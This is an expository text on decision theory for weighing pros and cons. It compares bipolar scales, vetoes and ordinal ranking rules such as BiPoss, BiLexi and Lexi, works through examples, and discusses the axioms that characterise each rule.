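Grabisch and colleagues first present eating chocolate as a typical case for two axes, because it is pleasant but may also make a person feel greedy. In a footnote, they then argue that it is a poor example, because chocolate is good on one criterion, taste, and bad on another, its effect on a person's diet. Each criterion has its own bipolar scale, from bad to good. The scale for taste runs from disgusting to delicious, with no taste at all as the neutral level.

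To support this, they replace the chocolate with steamed broccoli. Many people get no pleasure from broccoli but agree that it is good for them. A single pair of scores, for pleasure and greediness, cannot record that broccoli is healthy. With two bipolar criteria, an eater could give chocolate +3 for taste and −2 for diet, and broccoli −1 for taste and +2 for diet.

Splitting a criterion like this removes the need for two axes when a person can name the parts and judge each separately. A practical test is whether one part could change while the other stayed the same. A chocolate maker could change either the taste or the sugar content without changing the other, so taste and diet pass. The conflict remains, but it is now between two criteria, so the eater can handle it like a conflict between price and speed.

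The car buyer with reference speeds of 120 and 180 km/h is a harder case, because any change in top speed between these limits changes both scores. One could split top speed into two criteria, "not too slow" and "fast enough", but this would only rename the two axes. Dubois and colleagues do something similar when they list a two-sided feature as both a pro and a con. Because such a split is always possible, it does not prove that the original criterion had two parts.

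Splitting a criterion into subcriteria can also fail because a person cannot identify them. For example, a woman may feel strongly drawn to moving back to her home town and equally put off by it, without being able to say why. Grabisch and colleagues think most mixed feelings about a criterion come from hidden subcriteria, but they keep the two-axis model for cases where finding these is impossible or too difficult.

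Even a successful split may not be enough if the parts affect each other. If guilt about the diet spoils the taste, the eater cannot just add a fixed score for taste to a fixed score for diet. She needs a formula that accounts for this interaction, as the term v⁺⁻ does in the evaluative space model. And even with every criterion reduced to a single axis, she may still want to know how much counts for the chocolate overall and how much counts against it.

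### Cons that no pro can offset

In all these models, a large enough pro can make up for a con. This is not possible when a person applies constraints before wishes, as in the method Benferhat, Dubois, Kaci and Prade proposed in 2006. The person ranks the constraints by priority, so the method still works when no option meets them all.

Suppose Luc's most important constraint is his budget, followed by a reliable airline. He is considering three new holidays. The first is over budget but has a wonderful beach. The other two are affordable but use an unreliable airline, and one of them has a sea view. No holiday meets both constraints, but breaking the budget is worse, so he drops the first without considering its beach. The remaining two break the same constraint, so he chooses the one with the sea view he wants.

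This makes sense for someone with a severe nut allergy choosing a meal, since no flavour could make up for the danger, but it makes less sense for minor matters. If Luc listed "no more than one change of trains" as a constraint, even with the lowest priority, he would have to choose a dull holiday with one change over a marvellous one with two. The method therefore depends on Luc keeping ordinary dislikes out of his constraints.

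Vetoes in the Electre methods are less strict, because small disadvantages remain open to compensation. Öztürk and Tsoukiàs, in *Bipolar Preference Modelling and Aggregation in Decision Support*, explain the idea with a faculty choosing students for a management course. One candidate has better grades in almost everything but a very bad one in management science, where the other is excellent. Many members of the faculty would deny that the first candidate is better, but they would also deny that the two are equal. With some invented grades out of 20, the case might look like this:

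| | Maths | Law | Economics | Management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 15 | 14 | 15 | 5 |
| Ben | 12 | 11 | 12 | 17 |

Suppose the faculty uses the weighted majority rule, with a weight of 0.25 for each subject and a threshold of 0.6. Anna is ahead in three subjects, which gives her 0.75. But each subject can also have a *veto threshold*, the largest deficit that the faculty will overlook. If the veto threshold for management is 8 points, Anna's deficit of 12 exceeds it, so she does not count as at least as good as Ben, whatever her other grades. Ben has only 0.25, so he does not count as at least as good as Anna either. The two are incomparable, as the faculty members thought.

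If Ben's grade in management were 12, Anna's deficit would be 7 and she would win. For any deficit below the threshold, whether 1 point or 7, she loses only the weight of the subject. Grabisch and colleagues show that a veto can be written as a very large negative number. If a vetoed subject contributes −2, Anna's total falls to −1.25, and even perfect grades elsewhere could not raise it to 0.6. The result therefore depends heavily on where the threshold is set, and the faculty may find it hard to explain why a deficit of 8 points is tolerable and one of 9 is not.

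A veto also differs from a constraint because it depends on the other options. A minimum grade of 10 in management would exclude Anna whoever else applied. The veto depends on the gap between her grade and Ben's. If Ben also had a 6, there would be no veto and Anna would win easily, although both would be weak in the main subject of the course.

### Lack of support and opposition

Öztürk and Tsoukiàs think the usual veto rule throws away information because it reduces two questions to one answer. The first is whether a claim such as "Anna is at least as good as Ben" has enough support, and the second is whether there is enough opposition to it. A claim can lack support without facing serious opposition, so the answer to one question does not settle the other.

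They illustrate this with the United Nations Security Council, which has 15 members. A resolution needs nine votes, or three fifths of the members, and any of the five permanent members can block it by voting against. Support adds up across members, but opposition does not have to, because one veto is enough. A permanent member also has no more power than any other to get a resolution passed. In practice an abstention is not a veto, so the council can be in four situations:

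| | No veto | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| At least nine votes in favour | Ten in favour, five abstain: passes | Fourteen in favour, one permanent member against: fails |
| Fewer than nine votes in favour | Eight in favour, seven abstain: fails | Six in favour, one permanent member against, eight abstain: fails |

Three of the four resolutions fail, but a diplomat would respond to each failure differently. The resolution with eight votes needs one more supporter, while the one with fourteen needs a change that satisfies the permanent member.

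Öztürk and Tsoukiàs keep these situations apart by using two relations instead of one. The first holds if there are sufficient positive reasons to say that option x is at least as good as option y. The second holds if there are sufficient negative reasons against saying so. Each relation has its own measure of strength and its own threshold. Keeping the two separate also helps when decisions pass through several levels. If each department in a university reports only "yes" or "no", the central committee cannot tell whether a department that said "no" opposes a candidate or merely lacks enthusiasm.

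Positive and negative reasons can even come from a single criterion. In another of their examples, one item will cost between 100 and 130 and a second between 110 and 120. The first is cheaper if both prices turn out low and more expensive if both turn out high. Splitting the criterion, which worked for chocolate, would not help here because the conflict comes from uncertainty about a single quantity, the price.

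Keeping the good and the bad apart is hard when someone has to produce a ranking. Öztürk and Tsoukiàs suggest ranking options by a score. An option gains a point for each rival if there are positive reasons to think it at least as good as the rival, and a point if there are negative reasons against thinking the rival at least as good as it. It loses points in the same way when the reasons favour the rival. Anna gains a point for her better grades and loses one because of the veto, and the reverse holds for Ben. If they are the only candidates, both score 0 and tie in the ranking, even though the faculty members denied that they were tied.

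### Two routes to a verdict

Leila Amgoud and Henri Prade, who study how computers can use arguments to make and explain decisions, sort the principles for comparing options into three classes. *Unipolar* principles use only the pros or only the cons, for example by choosing the option with the fewest cons. *Bipolar* principles use both and keep track of which is which. *Non-polar* principles merge an option's pros and cons into a single overall argument with no separate positive and negative parts. By this classification, the constraints-first method applies one unipolar principle after another.

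Someone who does want a single verdict can merge the two sides at different stages. Grabisch and colleagues describe two routes, for which they borrow the names "compare then aggregate" and "aggregate then compare" from Patrice Perny. On the first route, the person merges the good and the bad within each criterion and then combines the results:

F(u₁(x₁⁺, x₁⁻), …, uₙ(xₙ⁺, xₙ⁻))

Here xᵢ⁺ and xᵢ⁻ are the good and bad scores on criterion i, uᵢ merges them, and F combines the n results. On the second route, she combines everything good across the criteria, does the same for everything bad, and merges the two totals at the end:

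F(u⁺(x₁⁺, …, xₙ⁺), u⁻(x₁⁻, …, xₙ⁻))

Suppose a buyer rates a car's speed 4 for its good side and 3 for its bad side, and its price 2 for good and 3 for bad. If she only adds and subtracts, she gets the same result whether she merges good and bad within each attribute first or totals them separately. Merging first gives +1 for speed and −1 for price, which add up to 0. Totaling separately gives 6 for and 6 against, and the difference is again 0.

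The routes can give different results if she uses any other formula. For example, she might double every negative balance because shortcomings bother her more than advantages please her. On the first route, price then counts as −2 and the car scores −1, which is slightly bad. On the second route, the only balance is 0, so the car still scores 0 after doubling.

The routes also preserve different information. After the first step of the first route, the buyer knows that the price is the problem and could ask for a discount, but she cannot see from +1 and −1 that she had strong feelings both ways about each criterion. After the first step of the second route, she has 6 for and 6 against, which distinguishes this car from one with nothing to be said for or against it, but she can no longer see which criterion to complain about. Cumulative prospect theory uses the second route. Some rules for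 ranked arguments, including the Pareto rule and bivariate levelwise tallying (BiLexi), skip the final merger and compare options on each side separately, which leaves some pairs of options incomparable.

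## How can options be compared when arguments can only be ranked by strength?

Luc knows which of his arguments are strong and which are weak, but he has no numbers to add up. Dubois and colleagues define six rules for choosing between options using only this information. Simple counting, which ignores strength, is a seventh rule. Luc chooses option a under two of the seven rules and option b under two others. He is indifferent under another two and cannot decide under the last.

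### Sorting arguments by strength

The theory treats an option as a set of arguments. If A is the set for option a, then A⁺ contains its pros and A⁻ its cons. Every argument has a strength on a scale with a finite number of levels. The lowest level, 0, means that the argument does not matter. Luc's scale has three levels: 0, weak and strong. Pros and cons share the scale, so his strong pro matters as much as any one of his strong cons. His two lists come down to these numbers:

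| | Strong pros | Strong cons | Weak pros | Weak cons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option a | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Option b | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Dubois and colleagues make two assumptions about strength. The first is that the levels are far apart. Each is an *order of magnitude* above the next, so no number of weak arguments outweighs a single strong one. The second, which they call *focalization*, is that a group of pros or a group of cons is only as strong as its strongest member:

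OM(A) = the highest strength of any argument in A

OM stands for order of magnitude. An empty group has strength 0. On this assumption, the tennis court, pool and disco together still give only a weak reason to choose option b, and the price and the airline together are no stronger than the price alone. The rules that count arguments relax the second assumption.

Under all seven rules, option a is at least as good as option b if a has every pro that b has and no con that b lacks.

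### Comparing the strongest pro and the strongest con

The Pareto rule takes its name from the idea in economics that one thing is better than another if it is better in some respect and worse in none. Here there are two respects, the strongest pro and the strongest con:

A ≽ B if and only if OM(A⁺) ≥ OM(B⁺) and OM(A⁻) ≤ OM(B⁻)

Luc's best reason for option a is strong, and his best reason for option b is weak. His most serious reason against each option is strong. Option a is better on its pros and equal on its cons, so he chooses it.

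The Pareto rule never compares a pro with a con, so even someone who cannot say whether the landscape matters as much as the price can use it. But for the same reason, it cannot settle some very simple choices. Dubois and colleagues give the example of Lucy, who is short of money and plans to spend the summer at home. Her brother then invites her to his splendid estate on the Riviera, where the only drawback is that she finds her sister-in-law mildly annoying. Most people would expect Lucy to go. The Pareto rule cannot rank her two options, because staying home has no pros or cons, so going is better when the strongest pros are compared and worse when the strongest cons are compared. The same happens whenever one option has at least one pro and one con and the other has neither.

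The rule can also produce the wrong choice. Luka is choosing between two gyms. Both are very expensive, which he considers a strong con. Gym a is also in an inconvenient place, which he considers a medium con, but it has a squash court that he may never use, which he considers a weak pro.

| | Pros | Cons |
|---|---|---|
| Gym a | squash court (weak) | price (strong); location (medium) |
| Gym b | none | price (strong) |

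The strongest con of both gyms is the price, so they are equal on cons. Gym a has a squash court and the other gym has no pros, so Luka joins gym a, even though its location is inconvenient and he may not use the court. The location matters more to him than the court, but the rule doesn't count it because it isn't the strongest con.

### Letting the strongest argument decide

Lucy's problem disappears if she may weigh the estate against her sister-in-law. The bipolar possibility rule (BiPoss) allows this by counting a con of one option as a pro of the other. Bonnefon and colleagues call it "my enemy's enemies". A person using it puts the pros of a and the cons of b in one group, and the pros of b and the cons of a in another. The group with the strongest argument wins:

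A ≽ B if and only if max(OM(A⁺), OM(B⁻)) ≥ max(OM(B⁺), OM(A⁻))

A misprint in the article by Bonnefon and colleagues puts the same expression on both sides of this inequality, which would make every pair of options tie. A shorter paper by Bonnefon and Fargier, *Comparing sets of positive and negative arguments*, gives the correct formula.

Lucy has a strong reason to go and only a weak reason to stay, so she goes. When options have only cons, a person using BiPoss picks the one whose worst con is mildest, the cautious rule the statistician Abraham Wald proposed for decisions under uncertainty. When they have only pros, she picks the one with the strongest pro. *Qualitative Bipolar Decision Rules*, a review of this approach, reduces BiPoss to concentrating on the most important arguments and treating an argument against one alternative as an argument for the other.

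For Luc, the landscape and the undemocratic government favour option a, while the price and the airline favour option b. Both sides have strong arguments, so the options tie and he may toss a coin. Luka's gyms, a and b, also tie, because each gym's price counts in favour of the other and no other argument is as strong.

Luka's tie is an example of the *drowning effect*, in which strong arguments prevent weaker ones from having any influence, even when the strong arguments don't distinguish the options. It can also happen with pros. If two hotels have the same magnificent view and only one has a pool, a guest using BiPoss is indifferent between them.

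BiPoss therefore leaves many choices undecided, but the preferences it does give are hard to dispute because all the strongest arguments favor the same option. Dubois and colleagues look for rules that *refine* it. A refinement keeps every strict preference of the original rule and may add others between options that were tied or incomparable. The next four rules all refine BiPoss.

### Ties and conflicts

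Suppose Luc is considering a trip to an extraordinary, little-known part of a rainforest, but the trip would be very dangerous. The attraction and the danger are equally strong. Under BiPoss, the trip ties with staying at home, so he should be content to toss a coin. Dubois and colleagues think a person in this position does not know what he prefers.

Their implicative rule separates such conflicts from ties. Like BiPoss, it considers only the highest level of strength found in either option, which they call δ. But it checks the pros and the cons separately. Option a is at least as good as option b if both of these statements are true:

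- If b has a pro at level δ, so does a: OM(B⁺) = δ ⇒ OM(A⁺) = δ.
- If a has a con at level δ, so does b: OM(A⁻) = δ ⇒ OM(B⁻) = δ.

The rainforest trip has both a pro and a con at the highest level, and staying at home has neither. The con prevents the trip from being at least as good as home, and the pro prevents home from being at least as good as the trip, so the two are incomparable. Under this rule, options are incomparable only when one has both a pro and a con at the highest level and the other has nothing that strong. Lucy's invitation does not meet this condition because her sister-in-law is only a weak con, so Lucy goes to the Riviera.

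Luc's holiday option a also contains a conflict, since its beautiful landscape is a pro and its very high price is a con, both at the highest level of strength. Option b has an equally strong con but no pro that strong, so Luc chooses a.

This choice depends on the rule ignoring the number of arguments. Option a has two strong cons and option b has one, but under the rule it matters only whether an option has any. Even if Luc found ten more strong cons of option a, he would still have to choose it.

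The implicative rule does not avoid the drowning effect either. Both of Luka's gyms have a con at the highest level and neither has a pro there, so they still tie. Similarly, the rule does not distinguish a very expensive hotel with a pool from an equally expensive one without a pool.

### Crossing out what the options share

An obvious remedy for Luka is to ignore the price, since he will pay it whichever gym he joins. The Discri rule, whose name refers to arguments that discriminate between options, does this before applying BiPoss:

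A ≽ B if and only if A∖B is at least as good as B∖A under BiPoss

Here A∖B is the set of arguments that apply to a but not to b. After Luka crosses out the price, gym a has a medium con (its location) and a weak pro, and gym b has no arguments left. The strongest remaining argument is the con against gym a, so he joins gym b.

Discri satisfies *preferential independence*, the principle that arguments shared by two options should not affect which of them a person prefers. Bonnefon and colleagues give the example of Francine, who prefers a film with an actress she likes to a film she knows nothing about. She then learns that her favourite director made both films. Under the Pareto rule, BiPoss or the implicative rule, she becomes indifferent, because the director is a strong pro for each film and the actress is only a weak one. Discri ignores the director because both films share that pro,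 so she still prefers the film with the actress.

One can also cross out shared arguments and then apply the implicative rule instead of BiPoss. Bonnefon and colleagues include this combination among the eight rules they study. Under this combination, Lucy goes to the Riviera, Luka joins gym b, and Luc chooses option a.

But crossing out works only when the options share exactly the same argument. Suppose gym b is cheap but requires a two-year contract, which Luka dislikes as much as the price of gym a. The gyms now have no shared argument to cross out, and each has one strong con, so Luka is again indifferent under Discri, even though gym a also has a poor location. Luc's holidays share no arguments either, so Discri gives the same tie as BiPoss.

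### Counting arguments level by level

If the contract and the price are equally bad, it should not matter that they are different cons, so Luka could cancel one against the other. In general, he could cancel a pro of one gym against an equally strong pro of the other, and do the same with cons. This amounts to counting the arguments at each level of strength.

Bivariate levelwise tallying (BiLexi) compares two options by counting the pros and cons of each, one level at a time, starting at the highest. If the options have equally many pros and equally many cons at a level, the comparison moves down to the next. It stops at the first level where either count differs, and an option wins there if it has at least as many pros as the other and no more cons. "Lexi" is short for "lexicographic", which describes the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first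 letters are the same.

In symbols, let A⁺(λ) be the pros of option a at level λ and A⁻(λ) its cons at that level, and let vertical bars stand for the number of arguments in a set. If δ* is the highest level where |A⁺(λ)| ≠ |B⁺(λ)| or |A⁻(λ)| ≠ |B⁻(λ)|, then:

A ≽ B if and only if |A⁺(δ*)| ≥ |B⁺(δ*)| and |A⁻(δ*)| ≤ |B⁻(δ*)|

If the counts are equal at every level, the options tie.

Luka now joins gym b, whether its strong con is the price or the contract. Each gym has one strong con, so he compares them at the medium level, where only gym a has a con. Luc stops at the strong level, where option a has one pro and two cons, and option b has no pros and one con. Option a is better on pros but worse on cons, so the holidays are incomparable and Luc doesn't go on to consider the tennis court.

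Dubois and colleagues defend using a rule that counts arguments in a theory that otherwise avoids numbers. They argue that arguments at a given level of strength can be counted even if the strength itself has no numerical value. Counting them assumes only that one argument cancels another of the same strength.

Levelwise tallying (Lexi) goes one step further by letting a pro cancel an equally strong con of the same option. At each level, a person subtracts the number of cons from the number of pros to get a score for each option. The higher score at the highest level wins, and if the scores are equal, she moves down a level. Option a is strictly better than option b if there is some level λ where

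|A⁺(λ)| − |A⁻(λ)| > |B⁺(λ)| − |B⁻(λ)|

and the two scores are equal at every higher level. If the scores are equal at all levels, the options tie. Under Lexi, two options are never incomparable.

| Level | Option a | Option b |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Weak | 0 − 0 = 0 | 3 − 0 = 3 |

The landscape, a strong pro, cancels one of option a's two strong cons, leaving each holiday with one strong con. Luc then compares the weak arguments and chooses option b for its tennis court, pool and disco. Franklin's two-column method is similar, but he could also strike out one important pro against two lesser cons, whereas Lexi only cancels arguments of equal strength.

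Luc should use Lexi if he thinks a beautiful landscape can make up for an airline with a terrible reputation. If he does not, he should use BiLexi, because cancelling the two would hide what makes the decision difficult. Under BiLexi, the rainforest trip is incomparable with staying at home. Under Lexi, the trip's attraction and danger cancel, so it ties with staying at home, and a free T-shirt would be enough to make him go.

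BiPoss, Discri, BiLexi and Lexi form a sequence in which each rule refines the one before. If Luc strictly prefers one option to another under one of these rules, he also does so under all the later ones. The implicative rule also refines BiPoss, but it does not belong to this sequence, since Luc chooses option a under the implicative rule and option b under Lexi. Two rules that refine BiPoss can therefore contradict each other, because BiPoss leaves so many ties to break.

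### Counting without regard to strength

Plain tallying is the simplest of the seven rules. A person subtracts the total number of cons from the total number of pros and chooses the option with the higher result:

A ≽ B if and only if |A⁺| − |A⁻| ≥ |B⁺| − |B⁻|

Under tallying, option a scores 1 − 2 = −1 and option b scores 3 − 1 = 2, so Luc chooses b. He also chooses b under Lexi, but there the weak pros matter only because the strong arguments balance. Tallying gives every argument the same weight, so a disco always counts as much as an undemocratic government. This is a problem in Lucy's case, where the estate is one pro and her sister-in-law is one con, so going to the Riviera scores 0, the same as staying at home. Luka's gyms tie at −1.

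The table gives the results of all seven rules.

| Rule | Luc's holidays | Lucy's summer | Luka's gyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto | a | incomparable | a |
| BiPoss | tie | Riviera | tie |
| Implicative | a | Riviera | tie |
| Discri | tie | Riviera | b |
| BiLexi | incomparable | Riviera | b |
| Lexi | b | Riviera | b |
| Tallying | b | tie | tie |

If Lucy should go to the Riviera and Luka should join the better-located gym, only Discri, BiLexi, Lexi and the combination of crossing out shared arguments and applying the implicative rule give the right answer in both cases. But these four rules give different results for Luc: a tie under Discri, incomparability under BiLexi, option b under Lexi and option a under the combined rule.

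### Writing Lexi as a weighted sum

Although Lexi requires only a ranking of strengths, one can reproduce its results by adding up numbers. Dubois and colleagues number the levels from the bottom, so that level 1 is "does not matter", and give each argument at level i a weight of nⁱ, where n is the total number of arguments. An option's score is the total weight of its pros minus the total weight of its cons:

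score(A) = σ⁺(A⁺) − σ⁻(A⁻)

Here σ⁺ is the sum of the weights of the pros, and σ⁻ is the sum of the weights of the cons. For Luc, this formula gives the weights of 49 and 343 used earlier, so option a scores 343 − 686 = −343 and option b scores 147 − 343 = −196.

The formula works because the weights are widely spaced. Suppose two options first differ at level i, where option a is ahead by at least one argument. This gives it a lead of at least nⁱ. Arguments that both options share add the same amount to each score, so they don't affect the lead. At most n − 1 arguments lie at lower levels, and each weighs at most nⁱ⁻¹. Even if all of them favoured option b, they would add up to less than nⁱ. Lower levels can therefore determine the result only when the higher ones are equal, as Lexi requires.

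Other widely spaced weights would rank the options the same way, so the size of the gap between the scores has no meaning. If a weak argument weighed 1 and a strong one 4, for example, the scores would be −4 and −1, and option b would still be ahead.

In Luc's case the weights do not need to be widely spaced. If each strong argument weighs s and each weak one weighs w, option a scores s − 2s = −s and option b scores 3w − s. Option b is ahead by 3w whatever the two weights are, so anyone who gives Luc's four strong arguments the same weight and adds everything up will choose b. The spacing matters in other cases, such as a holiday with one strong pro and four weak cons. With weights of 343 and 49, this holiday scores 147, so it is better than staying at home. If a strong argument weighed only three times as much as a weak one, the holiday would be worse than staying at home.

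Since Lexi gives each option its own score, someone with fifty options can score each of them once and pick the highest. BiPoss does not allow this, because it puts the pros of one option in the same group as the cons of the other. The two rules are nevertheless closely related. Option a scores at least as high as option b under Lexi if

σ⁺(A⁺) + σ⁻(B⁻) ≥ σ⁺(B⁺) + σ⁻(A⁻)

Replacing each sum with the strength of its strongest argument turns this into BiPoss. Lexi's formula is also a special case of cumulative prospect theory.

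Dubois and colleagues offer a similar formula for BiLexi, in which a person compares the totals for pros and cons separately. The printed formula mistakenly compares pros with cons. It should evidently require option a to have at least as high a total for pros as option b and no higher a total for cons. But even the corrected formula does not match BiLexi in Lucy's case. The Riviera has higher totals than staying at home for both pros and cons, so the formula makes the two options incomparable, whereas under BiLexi she stops comparing at the strong level and chooses the Riviera.

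Two scores can represent BiLexi if each includes both pros and cons. In the first score, a pro outweighs all the cons at its level, and in the second, a con outweighs all the pros at its level. Both scores keep the wide spacing between levels. Option a is at least as good as option b if it does at least as well on both scores. Lucy's estate wins on both. Luc's option a wins on the first because of the landscape and loses on the second because of its additional strong con, so his holidays are incomparable, as BiLexi requires.

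### When no two arguments are equally strong

*Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) proposed a method called Take the Best for a different problem, guessing facts from limited knowledge, such as whether Hamburg or Cologne has more inhabitants. Someone who has heard of only one of the cities picks that one. Someone who has heard of both thinks of a *cue*, such as whether a city has a football team in the top German league. If one city has a team and the other is not known to have one, she picks the city with the team and stops. Otherwise she tries the next cue, and if she runs out of cues she guesses.

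One method is to consider cues in order of *validity* and decide by the first one that separates the options. A cue's validity is the proportion of correct answers it gives when it separates two options. *One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) applies this method to homelessness in American cities, using data from the 1980s. The most valid cue was rent control. When only one of two cities had it, that city had the higher rate of homelessness 90 per cent of the time. Neither Chicago nor New Orleans had rent control, so a person comparing them moves on to the second cue, a low vacancy rate. Only Chicago had one, so she correctly picks Chicago as the city with the higher rate and ignores the other four cues. If she compares Chicago with New York, which had rent control, she wrongly picks New York on the first cue.

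To apply Take the Best to pros and cons, one replaces validity with strength. As in BiPoss, an argument favours an option if it is a pro of that option or a con of the other. A person goes through the arguments from strongest to weakest and stops at the first one that applies to only one option. All the arguments must differ in strength so that there is always a single next argument to consider.

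Luka's three arguments meet this requirement. The price is the same for both gyms, so he moves on to the location. That counts against gym a, so he joins gym b without considering the squash court. Lucy decides to go based on her first argument alone, the estate.

If no two arguments are equally strong, Discri, BiLexi and Lexi all give the same result as Take the Best. Each level of strength then contains at most one argument. An argument that both options share drops out under Discri and adds the same amount to both options' counts under BiLexi and Lexi. At the first level where the options differ, exactly one of them has an argument. Under Discri, that argument is the strongest one left. Under BiLexi, it changes either the pros or the cons but not both, so no conflict can arise. Under Lexi, it makes one option's score 1 higher than the other's.

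Bonnefon and colleagues remark in a note that under these conditions every rule they study except tallying agrees with Take the Best. This claim is too strong, because Lucy still cannot decide under the Pareto rule even though the estate and the sister-in-law differ in strength. BiPoss and the implicative rule also fail to match Take the Best when both options share the strongest argument, as Luka's tie shows.

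Take the Best can also be written as a weighted sum. Gigerenzer and colleagues state a theorem that it performs exactly like a linear model in which each weight is larger than the sum of all the smaller ones, such as 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2020) similarly represents it with powers of 2, and tallying with weights that are all 1 or −1. If Luka gives the price a weight of 4, the location 2 and the squash court 1, gym a scores 1 − 2 − 4 = −5 and gym b scores −4. Doubling the weights is enough here because each level has only one argument, but Lexi needs wider spacing because a level may contain several.

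Luc cannot use Take the Best because four of his arguments are equally strong, so he has no reason to consider one before another. Lexi extends the method to cases like his. Dubois and colleagues count this in Lexi's favour, since psychologists have found Take the Best surprisingly accurate. Gigerenzer and colleagues report a comparison on 20 prediction problems, including house prices and school drop-out rates. On average, Take the Best predicted new cases better than multiple regression, a standard statistical method that combines all the cues, although Take the Best used fewer than a third of them.

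This record is weak support for using Lexi to choose a holiday. One can check a prediction of a city's homelessness rate against the actual rate, but the only measure of how good a holiday is for Luc is his own judgement. Gigerenzer and colleagues also attribute much of the method's success to its simplicity. A complicated formula can fit accidental patterns in a small sample and then fail on new cases, whereas a method that relies on a few good cues is less likely to. Luc is not estimating anything from a sample, so he does not gain this advantage. The same research shows that ignoring strength can work well in prediction. If people had every possible imperfect cue, counting them with equal weights would always give the correct answer, but that would not help someone decide whether to go to the Riviera.

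## What do the ranking rules assume, and what does each give up?

The seven rules disagree about Luc's holidays, and examples alone cannot settle which rule he should use, because people's intuitions about the examples differ too. Dubois and colleagues therefore also state general conditions, or *axioms*, that a sensible way of weighing pros and cons should meet, and prove which rules meet them. Someone who dislikes a rule's recommendation can then look for an axiom to reject.

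### The basic conditions

| Axiom | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity of arguments | A person can compare each argument, on its own, with having no arguments at all | Luc can say whether a disco alone makes a holiday better, worse or neither |
| Status quo consistency | An argument that is exactly as good as nothing never affects a choice | Luc doesn't care what colour the plane is, so repainting it changes nothing |
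| Positive monotony | An option stays at least as good as its rival if it gains pros or the rival loses some | If Luc prefers a, a free airport transfer for a does not make him choose b |
| Negative monotony | An option stays at least as good as its rival if it loses cons or the rival gains some | If Luc prefers a, a strike at b's airport does not make him choose b |
| Weak unanimity | An option that is at least as good on pros alone and on cons alone is at least as good overall | A flat with a nicer garden and milder damp is at least as good a flat |
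| Cancellation | Two pros that exactly offset the same con are equally strong, and so are two cons that exactly offset the same pro | If the price exactly offsets the landscape and would exactly offset a museum, the landscape and the museum matter equally |

There are a few more technical conditions. For example, strict preference must be transitive, and replacing an argument with a better one must never make an option worse. None of these conditions rules out using numbers, since a person who adds up signed weights also meets every condition in the table.

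### Two axioms for working without numbers

*Global negligibility* is the axiom that makes the theory one of ranks. If A ≻ B and C ≻ D, then A ∪ C ≻ B ∪ D, where ≻ means "is strictly better than" and ∪ means putting the arguments of two options together. Suppose Luc prefers a holiday with only the landscape to one with only a pool, and also to one with only a disco. If the landscape is both A and C, he must prefer it to the pool and the disco together. He can repeat the step with a tennis court, a sauna and any other feature he likes less than the landscape, and he must still prefer the landscape to all of them together. The gap between levels of strength therefore follows from this axiom.

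*Global closeness preservation* is the same condition with "at least as good as" in place of "better than". If the landscape is at least as good as a museum and at least as good as a beach, it must be at least as good as both together. Several equally strong pros are then worth no more than one. Couceiro, Dubois and colleagues (2019), in *New directions in ordinal evaluation*, call this by far the most debatable feature of BiPoss.

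### BiPoss and its ties

In their first theorem, Dubois and colleagues prove that BiPoss is the only complete rule that meets the basic conditions, global negligibility and global closeness preservation. Anyone whose preferences satisfy all these axioms chooses as if she had given each argument a strength and followed the strongest one.

The proof derives the strength of her arguments from her preferences, so it does not assume that she has already graded them. One pro is stronger than another if she would rather have the first alone than the second alone, and one con is stronger than another if she would rather avoid the first than the second. To compare a pro with a con, the theorist combines them in one option and asks whether she prefers it to having nothing. If she does, the pro is stronger. If she prefers having nothing, the con is stronger. If she is indifferent, they are equally strong.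 The cancellation axiom ensures that these comparisons form a single ranking.

The rest of the proof builds whole options out of such small comparisons. For Luc, it goes like this:

1. The landscape and the price together are as good as nothing, and so are the landscape and the airline. The landscape is also at least as good as the tennis court, the pool or the disco.
2. By closeness preservation, the landscape, price and airline together are at least as good as the tennis court, pool and disco together.
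3. Adding the undemocratic government to the second group cannot make it better, so option a is at least as good as option b.
4. In the other direction, the government is no worse than the price, and nothing is at least as good as the landscape and the price together. By closeness preservation, the government alone is at least as good as the landscape and the price together.
5. Adding the airline to a and the three weak pros to b cannot help a, so b is at least as good as a, and the holidays tie.

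For someone who thinks Luc should not be indifferent, the weak point is step 2. The landscape offsets the price and the airline separately, and closeness preservation lets it offset both at once.

The theorem depends on completeness, the assumption that a person can compare any two options. Without it, other rules become possible, including the Pareto rule, for which Dubois and Fargier had earlier given a separate set of axioms in *Qualitative decision making with bipolar information*.

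The price of BiPoss is that its indifference is not transitive. Suppose Luc has three plans for August:

- A: stay at home, with a free concert in the park (a weak pro).
- B: take the rainforest trip, which is extraordinary but very dangerous (a strong pro and a strong con).
- C: stay at home while the neighbours renovate (a weak con).

A ties with B because the trip has a strong argument on each side and the concert is too weak to count. B ties with C for the same reason. But when Luc compares A with C, there are no strong arguments to consider, and he prefers the concert to the noise. If he will swap any plan for one he likes equally well, he can go from A to B, then to C, and end up with a plan he likes less than A.

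Strict preference under BiPoss is still transitive, so Luc's strict preferences never form a cycle, and he can rule out C. But no scoring system can represent his ties. If A and B had the same score, and B and C had the same score, A and C would also have to tie, but Luc prefers A to C.

Under the implicative rule, the rainforest trip is instead incomparable with both ways of staying at home, and the whole relation becomes transitive. But Luc then can't use the rule to decide whether to take the trip.

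### Why shared arguments cause trouble

BiPoss also lets shared arguments affect a choice, so it violates preferential independence. No adjustment could avoid this, because closeness preservation and preferential independence contradict each other. For example, one hotel might have a magnificent view and another the same view and a pool. The view is at least as good as itself and at least as good as a pool, so by closeness preservation the view alone is at least as good as the view and the pool together. But a pool is better than nothing, so by preferential independence the hotel with both must be strictly better.

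Dubois and colleagues write that the conflict disappears when no two arguments are equally strong. This cannot be true of the axioms as they stand, since the conflict arises even though the pool is weaker than the view. It is true if negligibility and closeness preservation apply only to options with no arguments in common. The strongest argument then always favours one side alone, and Take the Best satisfies all the axioms.

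Even this restriction does not help when the arguments are equally strong. Suppose a landscape, a beach, a museum and a festival are equally strong pros. By preferential independence, the landscape and the beach together are better than either alone. If preferences are transitive, they are also better than the museum or the festival alone, since all four pros are equally strong. By negligibility, they must then be better than the museum and the festival together. But the same reasoning shows that the museum and the festival together are better than the landscape and the beach together.

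### What singles out Lexi

Any rule has to give up some property, and Dubois and colleagues keep preferential independence. Their second theorem is that Lexi is the only complete and transitive rule that satisfies preferential independence and refines BiPoss without changing the order of single arguments. The last condition excludes, for example, a rule under which Luc gives the landscape slightly more weight than other strong pros.

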